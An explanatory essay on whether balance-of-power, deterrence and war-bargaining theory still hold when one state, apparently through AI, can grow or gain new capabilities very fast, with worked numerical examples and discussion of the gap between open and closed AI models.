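# Balance of Power and Deterrence When One Actor Can Rapidly Change the Rules

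## What do balance-of-power and deterrence models hold fixed?

The balance of power and deterrence are the two best-known explanations of why armed states so often leave one another alone even though no government stands above them. A balance of power is a distribution of strength among states in which none can dominate the rest. The phrase also covers how states restore this distribution after somebody upsets it. Deterrence means preventing an action by making those considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. Both ideas are older than nuclear weapons, but scholars gave them most of their modern form in the decades after 1945. Those scholars usually assumed a fixed set of states, a known stock of weapons, and relative strength that stayed constant or changed gradually.

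That leaves open what happens when one actor can quickly create a capability that the others lack or have never thought of. AI has made the question practical. The RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House asked a group of specialists about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Their answers, collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), conflict. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, while Miles Brundage sees it in the speed of the race. James Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability at all. They disagree partly about which assumptions of the older theory would have to be abandoned, so it helps to set out those assumptions first.

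### Games and equilibria

Much of the older theory uses the language of game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Turocy and von Stengel explain in *Game Theory* (2003) that an analyst writes down a game by listing the players, the moves open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and each player's payoff for every outcome. A payoff is a number for how much a player likes the outcome, for whatever reason. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies one choice for every point at which the player might have to decide.

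A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It need not be a good outcome, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Turocy and von Stengel apply this game to arms races, among other things. If two states both hold back from arming, each gets 2. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a state gets one point more by arming (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so both arm and each gets 1. Both would prefer that neither had armed, but neither can bring that about alone.

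A small change to a game can greatly change its equilibrium. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's examples, an internet provider earns 2 from selling good service and 3 from selling bad service to a customer who has already signed. The customer anticipates bad service and doesn't sign, which leaves both with 1. Adding one move, a clause that lets the customer cancel, cuts the provider's payoff from bad service to 1. This creates a new equilibrium in which the provider sells good service, the customer buys it, and both get 2. The old equilibrium also remains, so the clause makes the better result possible but doesn't guarantee it.

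Game theorists often assume that a game's structure is common knowledge, meaning that all players know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Turocy and von Stengel count it as a virtue of game theory that the analyst has to list the players and their options explicitly, and for most purposes it is. But an option missing from the list has no effect on the solution, however much it would matter in the world.

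### The balance of power

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) was long the leading textbook on international relations, treated the balance of power as the result of several states each pursuing power. Statesmen could maintain it by arming, forming alliances, separating a rival from its allies, or compensating one another with territory. But Morgenthau recognized that nobody can measure national power very precisely, so a careful government wants a margin of safety, which looks much like superiority to its rivals.

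In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz explained the balance of power without relying on skilful statesmen. In Waltz's account, states live under anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above them to enforce agreements. States that want to survive must therefore look after themselves, and balances form repeatedly whether or not anyone aims at one. A threatened state can build up its own strength or join with others. In a later article, Waltz argued that the mix of these two responses depends on the number of great powers, and that how states provide for their security changes significantly when that number falls to two or to one.

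Both remedies take time, because armies need recruits and factories, and alliances need negotiation and some trust. The theory therefore assumes that other states can respond before the leader is too far ahead to counter, an assumption its exponents seldom had reason to spell out. (Whether those states could still combine against one that grew very fast is a question for coalition models.) The theory also assumes that governments know roughly who is strong, though Morgenthau thought their estimates were rougher than most of them admitted.

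### Deterrence and the second strike

"With enough military force a country may not need to bargain," the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, adding that how much is enough depends on what the opponent has. A defender that cannot make an attack impossible has to deter it by making it unattractive, which means influencing the adversary's intentions. For Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the hardest part was communicating one's own intentions. States bluff, and they also make sincere threats and then change their minds, so the defender has to make its threat persuasive.

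Suppose an attack would bring the attacker a gain G, retaliation would inflict a loss C on it, and the attacker thinks retaliation will follow with probability q. The basic condition for deterrence is that q × C is larger than G. With nuclear weapons C is enormous, so even a small q may seem enough.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that many eminent people had drawn this conclusion too quickly. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would first have to survive the attack. Even if they were dispersed across ten sites in extremely strong shelters, the odds of one surviving were about one in a million. The attack would therefore reduce q almost to zero while leaving C unchanged.

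What deters, then, is "a capability to strike second". A state has a secure second strike when its nuclear forces could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that such a force must clear. It has to:

- operate stably in peacetime, within a budget and without accidents
- survive the enemy's attack
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
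- get through the enemy's active defences, such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles
- destroy its targets despite shelters, dispersal and evacuation

The attacker can study the list of hurdles and pick the weakest point. Retaliation fails if any one hurdle stops it, so matching the enemy weapon for weapon is the wrong goal. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, likewise judged missile limits by how many missiles would survive an enemy first strike. By that test, a state with 100 missiles of which 5 would survive is worse off than one with 40 of which 20 would.

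*Stability* (1958), an American paper from the same year as Wohlstetter's, estimated that fewer than 100 delivered Soviet missiles could destroy the United States beyond recovery. It concluded that the best stability available rested on fear of mutual annihilation, unless someone could devise almost perfect controls or an effective defence against intercontinental missiles. That exception matters because a second strike is secure only against the attacks and defences that planners know about. Wohlstetter did not treat this security as permanent, and his survey of candidate American weapons included some that were "not yet gleams in anyone's eye".

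### Why fight at all?

Deterrence theorists ask what stops an attack, while political scientists who study bargaining find war itself puzzling. Fighting harms both sides, so both would have done better to adopt the eventual settlement at the start. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that a rational explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a deal that each preferred to fighting, and not just why war looked attractive to someone.

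Suppose, for example, that states A and B dispute a province worth 1. If they fought, A would win with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The winner would take the whole province, but the war would destroy 0.2 of its value. War therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for B. A does better than war with any share above 0.32, and B does better with any share above 0.48, which leaves A less than 0.52. Both states therefore do better than fighting under any division that gives A between 0.32 and 0.52. This set of peaceful settlements is the bargaining range.

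This set-up follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*. Let p be A's chance of winning a war and d the fraction of the disputed good that war would destroy. Both sides prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share is between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. The width of this range is d, so the more destructive a war would be, the more settlements both sides prefer to fighting.

Whether either side has reason to fight also depends on the status quo. If A already holds 0.40 of the province, neither side can gain by fighting. If A holds only 0.25, it would rather fight than accept that share. But B, knowing the numbers, can offer A 0.32 and keep 0.68, whereas war would have left B with only 0.48. B gains the entire 0.20 that fighting would have destroyed. Powell points out that in this model, when both sides are fully informed, B always prefers making a concession that satisfies A to fighting,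 however large the concession has to be.

Fearon states three conditions for the result. First, there must be a true probability of victory, and both states must know that it exists, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither state can be inclined to gamble with its survival. Third, they must be able to divide the prize. These conditions don't seem especially demanding. Fearon thinks side-payments, or in principle even a lottery, can make most prizes divisible, and Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided.

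Differing estimates of the odds are a greater obstacle to a settlement. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.4, but B puts its own at 0.9. A will not settle for less than 0.32. B now values war at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and will concede at most 0.28. No settlement is acceptable to both, although given the true odds, a range of settlements would still leave both better off than war. Fearon then asks why the two do not simply share what they know, and answers that each has private information and a motive to exaggerate.

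All of this is static, with two states, one prize, one value of p, one value of d, and war as the only way for things to go wrong.

### Three meanings of "changing the rules"

When people say that a new technology changes the rules, they may mean that a player has become stronger, that a player has found a new move, or that a new player has joined. These changes break different assumptions, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

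The mildest case is one in which a state only grows stronger. Suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize and that state A's chance of winning, p, is 0.4. Both states then prefer peace if A's share is between 0.32 and 0.52. If p rises to 0.5, the range moves up to 0.40–0.60, and a province already split with 0.45 to A can stay split that way. If p rises to 0.7 instead, the range becomes 0.56–0.76, and A prefers war to any settlement that kept the peace before. The old and new ranges stop overlapping when p rises by more than 0.25. Even then, the game has the same structure and both states can recalculate, so only the assumption that p is fixed has failed. Fearon argues that such a shift does not by itself make war rational, because the rising state could offer concessions now and later. The difficulty arises if nobody can trust that state to keep its word once it is strong, which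 theorists call a commitment problem.

A new move can invalidate a model's calculations. In 1956 P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel-winning physicist who had worked on military operations research during the war, published a study of atomic weapons in East-West relations. As Wohlstetter recounts, Blackett considered whether the military might be hiding an invention that changed the whole situation, and judged it "fairly safe to disregard this possibility". He also thought it unlikely that the Americans had made hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile. Within two years it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, which made his calculations about missile attacks on bomber bases worthless.

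Blackett did have the move on the list, though, and only gave it too low a probability, which ordinary game theory can handle. A move that is on nobody's list is harder to handle because there is no event to assign a probability to. The 0.4 in the province example is a judgement about the ways of fighting that the two governments can imagine. If A finds a way that B has never thought of, B will keep calculating with 0.4 without noticing anything wrong. The players then no longer share a complete list of moves, as the standard models assume, and theorists have had to build special models, called games with unawareness, to do without that assumption.

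Whether deterrence survives a new technology can depend on whether the technology adds strength or adds a move. In the RAND collection, Fearon grants that AGI might bring a state massive economic and conventional military advantages, but denies that this state could safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Those advantages would add strength, but overturning deterrence would take a new move, either a first strike that reliably disarmed the other side or a perfect defence, and Fearon does not expect AGI to provide one. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to acquire such a move may still attack to prevent it.

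New players break the assumption that the model already includes every relevant actor. In the province example, A and B need only satisfy each other. If a state C can help either of them or make its own claim, a split that satisfied both may no longer hold, because what each can expect from war now depends on whom C joins. This is why Waltz gave so much weight to the number of great powers. New players can also be non-state actors. Fearon's larger worry about AGI is that it could put biological, chemical or radiological weapons within reach of small groups and individuals. Threats of punishment suit governments, which have cities and a known location, but work poorly against anonymous attackers. Mueller notes that covert sabotage between states raises the same difficulty, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

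### What the older theories of change allowed for

Classical theory did address change. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski criticized balance-of-power writers for treating alliances as the main way states gain strength, when since the industrial revolution states had gained it mostly by growing at home. He thought the danger came when a dissatisfied challenger caught up with the dominant state. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that uneven growth drives change throughout the international system. Power shifts faster than the distribution of territory and prestige, he argued, and in the past a great war has usually closed the gap.

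These theories describe changes in strength that take decades. Rivals can track the changes through population counts and steel output, and they have time to arm, find allies or renegotiate. If the same shift took only a year or two, they would not have time for most of these responses, even if they could see exactly what was happening. Surprise is a separate problem from speed, because even a capability that took twenty years to build in secret would appear suddenly to rivals who had prepared for something else.

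Organski's and Gilpin's theories also assume that rivals can copy the leading state's capabilities. Organski's challengers rose by industrialising, as the leading state had done before them. Gilpin expected a dominant state's techniques to spread to its rivals and erode its lead. In both theories, this copying works against lasting dominance. A capability that one actor could keep to itself would remove that check for as long as the monopoly held.

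## Can other states still combine against one that is growing very fast?

Suppose that states A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, meaning whatever mixture of money, factories and soldiers wins wars. A could beat either B or C in a one-on-one war. In the main formal models of the balance of power, all three still survive, even if none of them cares about the others. This result comes from adding up the resources of each possible coalition, so the effect of rapid growth is fairly easy to work out.

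### Who can eliminate whom

Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* assumes anarchy and a single, infinitely divisible resource that every state wants and that also determines who wins conflicts. In the simplest version, the side with more resources wins and takes the loser's. Suppose three states hold 120, 100 and 80. The total is 300, so any state or coalition with more than 150 can defeat everyone else. No state has that much alone, but every pair does (220, 200 or 180).

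If A attacks C and B stays out, A ends up with 200 against B's 100, and B is its next target. B therefore has a selfish reason to defend C, and the two together have 180 to A's 120. C has the same reason to defend B.

It is less obvious why A and B don't divide C between them. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, models this kind of case as a game in which attackers absorb a victim's resources gradually and states can redirect their forces at any time. Suppose C resists B, which leaves A free to take C's resources. Once A has taken more than 30 units, it holds over half of all resources and can eliminate B too. B has to switch to C's side before then, and C survives with whatever it has left. How much that is depends on how quickly A absorbs resources and how quickly B can redirect its forces. Wagner suggests the US-Soviet quarrel over dividing Germany as a possible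 example.

C may also be able to buy its way out. Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that a victim could hand one attacker just enough to bring it to exactly half. If C gives A 30 units, the three have 150, 100 and 50. B and C together can now hold A off but can't beat it. Neither of them will help A against the other, since any gain at all would take A past half. Nobody can profitably attack anybody. (Wagner adds that this works only if B has no chance to make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete.)

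These results depend on allies distrusting each other. If A and B could sign an enforceable treaty under which A took 30 of C's units and B took 50, each would have 150, neither could beat the other, and C would be eliminated. This helps explain why Wagner concludes that making agreements more binding may make an international system less stable. He also finds that systems of two to five states can be stable, that three is in a well-defined sense the most stable number, and that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal.

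Balancing fails when one state holds more than half of all resources, because it then has more than all the others combined. B and C can still ally, and will have strong reason to, but they will lose even if they fight together.

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in *The Balance of Power* (1989), distinguish system stability, in which no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty, from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. If A came to hold more than half of the system's resources purely by growing at home, resource stability would last throughout, but system stability would end. A would also have attacked no one, so B and C would have no invasion to rally against. The book includes growth and preventive war in its theory, but bargaining models of shifting power are needed to address whether B and C would fight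 to stop A in time.

Later models are less reassuring, even without a runaway leader. In *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin), three fully informed players bargain once and always avoid war, but the threat of war determines who allies with whom. A stronger ally makes an alliance more threatening but demands a larger share of the gains, so some states balance against the strong and others join them. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose strength rises and falls over time, partly by chance and partly through what each chooses to consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them. Roughly, a war does its damage once, whereas the winner gains from a rival's absence in every later year, so a state that cares about the distant future gives the damage little weight.

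Krainin and Wiseman find that peace among less patient countries is easier to sustain when they are equally strong, or when something keeps any inequality from changing. The number of countries has no consistent effect, which fits poorly with Wagner's preference for three. A state that is growing very fast removes both conditions, because it makes strength unequal and keeps changing the size of the gap.

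### How long B and C have

B and C together have 180, so A has to grow by half to match them. If A's strength doubles every T years and the others don't grow, this takes T × log₂(1.5) years, or about 0.585 × T. If B and C double every U years, it takes about 0.585 ÷ (1/T − 1/U) years.

| A doubles every | B and C stand still | B and C grow half as fast as A |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 17.5 years | 35 years |
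| 5 years | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | 7 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 7 months |

Countries have recently taken roughly thirty years to double their output. If B and C grow at the same rate as A, A never catches up with them, however fast all three grow. B and C therefore have to worry about the difference in growth rates.

Alliances can form quickly after an invasion. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a mutual assistance agreement on 12 July 1941, 20 days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Finland had not been invaded when it applied to join NATO in May 2022. Joining still took eleven months, even though Russia was at war in Ukraine and Finland had cooperated with NATO for decades. Sweden applied at the same time and needed almost two years. In eleven months, a state that doubles every five years would grow from 120 to about 136, and the alliance against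 it would still work. A state that doubles every six months would grow from 120 to about 430.

Rearmament is even slower. Even at wartime speed, the US Navy took from April 1941 to the end of 1942 to build the aircraft carrier *Essex*. In 2026 the United States is still building its planned fleet of twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines first deploys, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the time the submarines retired.

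So if A doubles every five years, B and C have time to negotiate and perhaps to build something too. If it doubles every six months, they can at best pool what they already have, and only if they start almost immediately. They could still stop A after two months, when it has 151, but not after four, when it has 190.

This arithmetic treats strength as one number that grows smoothly, and no large economy has ever doubled in six months. Some AI capabilities have, but the disagreement is over whether a country's total strength could grow that fast.

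### Outgrowing everyone without a fight

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, contains the most developed argument that one country could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". People usually imagine a military lead, but the paper considers whether the country ahead in AI could gain the same advantage through economic growth alone, without breaking any international norms.

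Under ordinary exponential growth, if two countries both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate itself rises. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate, so the ratio between the two countries' outputs increases. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

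Apply it to A, B and C, with k set so that A starts out growing at 3% a year, B at 2.5% and C at 2%. After 20 years they have about 300, 200 and 133. A passes half of the total in about year 23, and by year 33 it has roughly 94%. (The formula goes to infinity shortly afterwards, so its last years shouldn't be taken literally.)

The result changes if B and C trade so freely that they amount to one economy. The pair then starts at 180, with a growth rate of 4.5%, and after 20 years it has 1,800 while A has 300. B and C have balanced against A without raising an army. Forethought likewise concludes that if the rest of the world trades with itself, one country can outgrow it only by starting with more than half of world output. This is the same half-of-resources threshold as before, although this model does not include fighting.

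The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to other output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives roughly that figure.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A bloc is therefore more likely to outgrow the countries it excludes than a single country is to outgrow the rest of the world, and American export controls on AI chips are arguably a first step toward such a bloc.

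No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers across the world, including the Dutch firm ASML, which makes lithography machines. A sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Forethought argues that a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half after such a break. The country could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get terms that preserved its lead. If output were doubling every few months, a temporary loss might seem minor.

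Another objection is that people may not join a bloc if they expect some of its members to exclude them later. Suppose a hundred people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could form a smaller bloc and outgrow the other 25. If the 51 foresee this, they may prefer never to start, which is the same reason B doesn't let A finish off C in Wagner's model. Forethought thinks this objection could fail if a shared ideology held the bloc together, if AI made promises enforceable, or if the bloc were one country whose government could keep it from splitting. As in Wagner's result about binding agreements, better promises inside the bloc make things worse for everyone outside it.

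A lead in output might also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that temporarily had 90% of the world economy could use that time to claim most of the rest. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of the economy could claim more than 60% of that energy. It also sets aside the possibility that other states would intervene by force. This is a major omission, because nuclear weapons put some limit on what a country can achieve with greater resources, and excluded states that had them would presumably notice they were being excluded.

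### Copying, theft and slow adoption

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is diffusion, the same copying that works against lasting dominance in Organski's and Gilpin's theories. Copying helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. AI seems easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a graph of performance against computing time alone helped others reproduce it. Competitors can also train their models on the outputs of a model they rent, a practice called distillation. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the White House accused Chinese firms of illicit distillation in July 2026, within a week of the Chinese company Moonshot releasing its Kimi K3 model.

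Ordinary commerce might spread the technology even more widely than theft. An AI that can design robots still needs factories and workers to build them, and most of those are outside the United States. American firms could earn a lot by selling AI advice to German manufacturers, for example, but the resulting robots would be in Germany and would build more robots there. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought thinks that would take a large and well-coordinated effort, most likely by a bloc determined to exclude authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

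A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* doesn't expect diffusion to last, because leaks depend on people. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, no human will know anything worth stealing, so foreign intelligence services will have nobody to recruit. With a head start of years, or maybe months, even a small nation could then outgrow the rest, provided that nobody attacked or embargoed it. This seems right about human spies, but it assumes that AIs are easy to keep from leaking, and it doesn't address the German factories.

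Political scientists who study military technology disagree about who gains when new technology is hard to master. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become so complex that stolen designs are of limited use without their engineers' experience. Imperial Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years, but China struggled for much longer to match American stealth fighters, despite extensive cyber espionage. If the same applies to weapons that AI helps to build, followers will catch up more slowly than the ease of copying software suggests.

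Other research suggests that the leader will be slow too. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that adopting an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change. Britain had the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around carriers. Jeffrey Ding made a similar case about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that the United States overtook Britain more by spreading new machinery and engineering skill widely through its industry than by inventing the most important things first.

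Several officials interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also saw adoption as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), sceptics of rapid change stress that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

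Slow adoption of AI by A helps B and C, because A's strength then doubles more slowly than the capability of its best model. But this friction comes from organisations being run by people, and an AI capable enough to reorganise a shipyard would presumably reduce it, though nobody has good evidence on how much.

### How big are AI leads now?

Researchers have no accepted measure of a country's strength in AI, but they can measure the gap between closed models, which companies offer only as a service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since the best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese and the best closed ones American, this gap gives some indication of the distance between the two countries as well as of diffusion.

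Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, measures how long after the first closed model with an equal score each open-weight model was released. The lag is mostly between two and six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Ergo were 130 and 175 days behind their closed equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months.

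Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the estimate from private tests is probably more accurate. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the historical gap at six to eighteen months.

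Whether it matters if the lag is four months or nine depends on the doubling time. A follower on the same path as the leader but L months behind has 2^(−L/T) of its strength, where T is now the doubling time in months. Suppose two equal followers trail a leader whose strength doubles every six months. If they are four months behind, each has 63% of the leader's strength, and together they have 126%. If they are nine months behind, each has 35%, and together they have 71%. Two equal followers can outmatch the leader as long as they are less than one doubling time behind. With five-year doublings, a nine-month lag would hardly matter, because each follower would still have 90% of the leader's strength.

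The published estimates fall on both sides of that six-month line, but they are only a rough guide because benchmark scores don't measure national strength. AI capabilities also may not add up the way armies do. Two states with somewhat weaker models can share chips and data, but this doesn't automatically give them one better model, and a problem that neither model can solve may stay unsolved. If so, a coalition against a leader in AI is weaker than its members' combined strength suggests, and the 126% is too generous.

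The real gap may also be wider than the measured one. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up needs at least 64 AI accelerator chips, so Tom's Hardware notes that most people who have the weights can't run the model. The comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. And companies that publish weights now can stop doing so. @IT reports that companies are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, and that Meta has moved from open models to a closed one.

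If AI speeds up AI research, T could shrink while the lag in months stayed the same, and the lead would still grow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had still done less work than people.

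TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more work isn't necessarily faster progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data from OpenAI and Google with well-known forecasts and finds that the length of real research tasks AI can reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's steep progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. But he thinks automated research could bring a surge of fundamental advances as soon as 2027.

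So far there is little evidence of a runaway leader. AI now does a real share of the work at the frontier, but followers have stayed within months of it.

Even if rivals stay only a few months behind, the leader's capabilities might jump in that time. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and nobody could have predicted that they would appear at that level. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when, after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, they began solving long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects further capabilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but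 doesn't know what they will be.

If strength comes in steps like this, the smooth curve misrepresents A's growth. A might stay at 120 for a year and then jump to 200, while B and C are a few months from the same step and have no way of knowing it. Even if A grew smoothly, B and C would need accurate, recent figures. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. If A's strength doubled every six months, a government using an accurate estimate from two months earlier would put A at 120 when it had already reached 151.

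## When does a fast shift in power lead to war?

If B and C cannot outbuild A or form an alliance in time, they can still attack A before it grows stronger. Political scientists call this preventive war. In *Preventive War*, Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later" and adds that the particular quarrel between the two sides matters less than the question of power.

This reasoning doesn't explain a war by itself, since A could still try to prevent one by offering B concessions. But Fearon explains that B would need to receive some of those concessions in the future, when A will be strong enough to withhold them. We can work out fairly exactly how large and fast a shift has to be before this commitment problem causes a war.

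### What A can promise

In a longer version of the example with A and B, the province yields 1 every year, forever, to whoever holds it. Both states discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so next year's 1 is worth 0.9 today and the following year's is worth 0.81. The whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war in any year destroys a fifth of the province's value from then on, and the winner keeps the rest for good. A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and 0.8 from next year on.

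If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 and A can expect 3.2. The other 2 is lost to the war. A treaty that permanently gave B 60% of the province would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, so both would prefer it to war.

But by next year A could get 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 4, and B would be left with at most 3.6. The most A can offer B now is the whole province for this year, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 to B. That is less than the 4.8 B can get by fighting now, so B attacks. A would also have been better off under the treaty, and would bind itself to it if it could.

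Suppose instead that A's chance of winning rises to 0.6 next year and to 0.8 the year after. A can give B the whole province for two years, which makes peace worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3.6 = 4.82 to B, just enough to keep B from fighting. A has reason to keep the deal in the second year because fighting then would bring it 4.8, while waiting one more year is worth 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76. If the shift takes four equal steps, peace can be worth as much as 5.80 to B, so A can prevent war without giving up nearly everything. The total shift is the same in all three cases, but only the one-step shift causes a war.

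As Fearon puts it, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack by A. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it would have had a lot of bargaining power over the Americans if it had controlled much of the world's oil. In this account, both sides know all the numbers and neither changes its goals, so B doesn't need to be suspicious or badly informed to have this fear.

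A might do better by growing less. If its chance of winning rose to 0.7 instead of 0.8, peace could be worth 4.96 to B, and there would be no war. Fearon suggests that compensating rivals with territory, one of Morgenthau's ways of maintaining a balance, worked like this. This approach requires strength that states can hand over or limit, and a way to check that they have done so.

The First World War is a historical example of this. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Austria-Hungary from within. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't treat it as the only cause, since they hoped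 at first that Russia would give way over Serbia.

### Powell's condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, turned this reasoning into a general condition, and his later article on commitment problems gives its simplest form. With A as the rising state, bargaining breaks down if

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

- δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example.
- M_A(t) is the payoff that A can guarantee itself from time t onward, whatever B does. Here A gets it by fighting.
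- M_A(t+1) is the same guarantee one period later.
- M_B(t) is what B can guarantee itself from time t onward.
- V is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. (Powell writes B for this.)

The left side is how much A's guarantee grows in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each actor has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the one-step example, A's guarantee rises by 2.56, from 3.2 to a discounted 5.76, while the surplus is only 2. In the two-step version, the first rise is 1.12, well under 2.

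For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes much simpler. Let Δ be the jump in A's chance of winning, with d again the share that war destroys. War follows if

Δ(1 − d) > d

The jump multiplied by the share that survives a war has to exceed d, the share that a war destroys. If d is 0.2, any jump above 0.25 is enough. The old and new bargaining ranges in the one-period province example also stopped overlapping at 0.25.

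Powell proved that if the condition holds somewhere along every path that avoids waste, the game has no efficient equilibrium, so better diplomacy can't produce one. He also showed that the condition never holds in an ordinary repeated game, where the players face the same situation every time. Many reassuring results about cooperation come from repeated games, so they don't carry over to a world in which relative strength is changing quickly.

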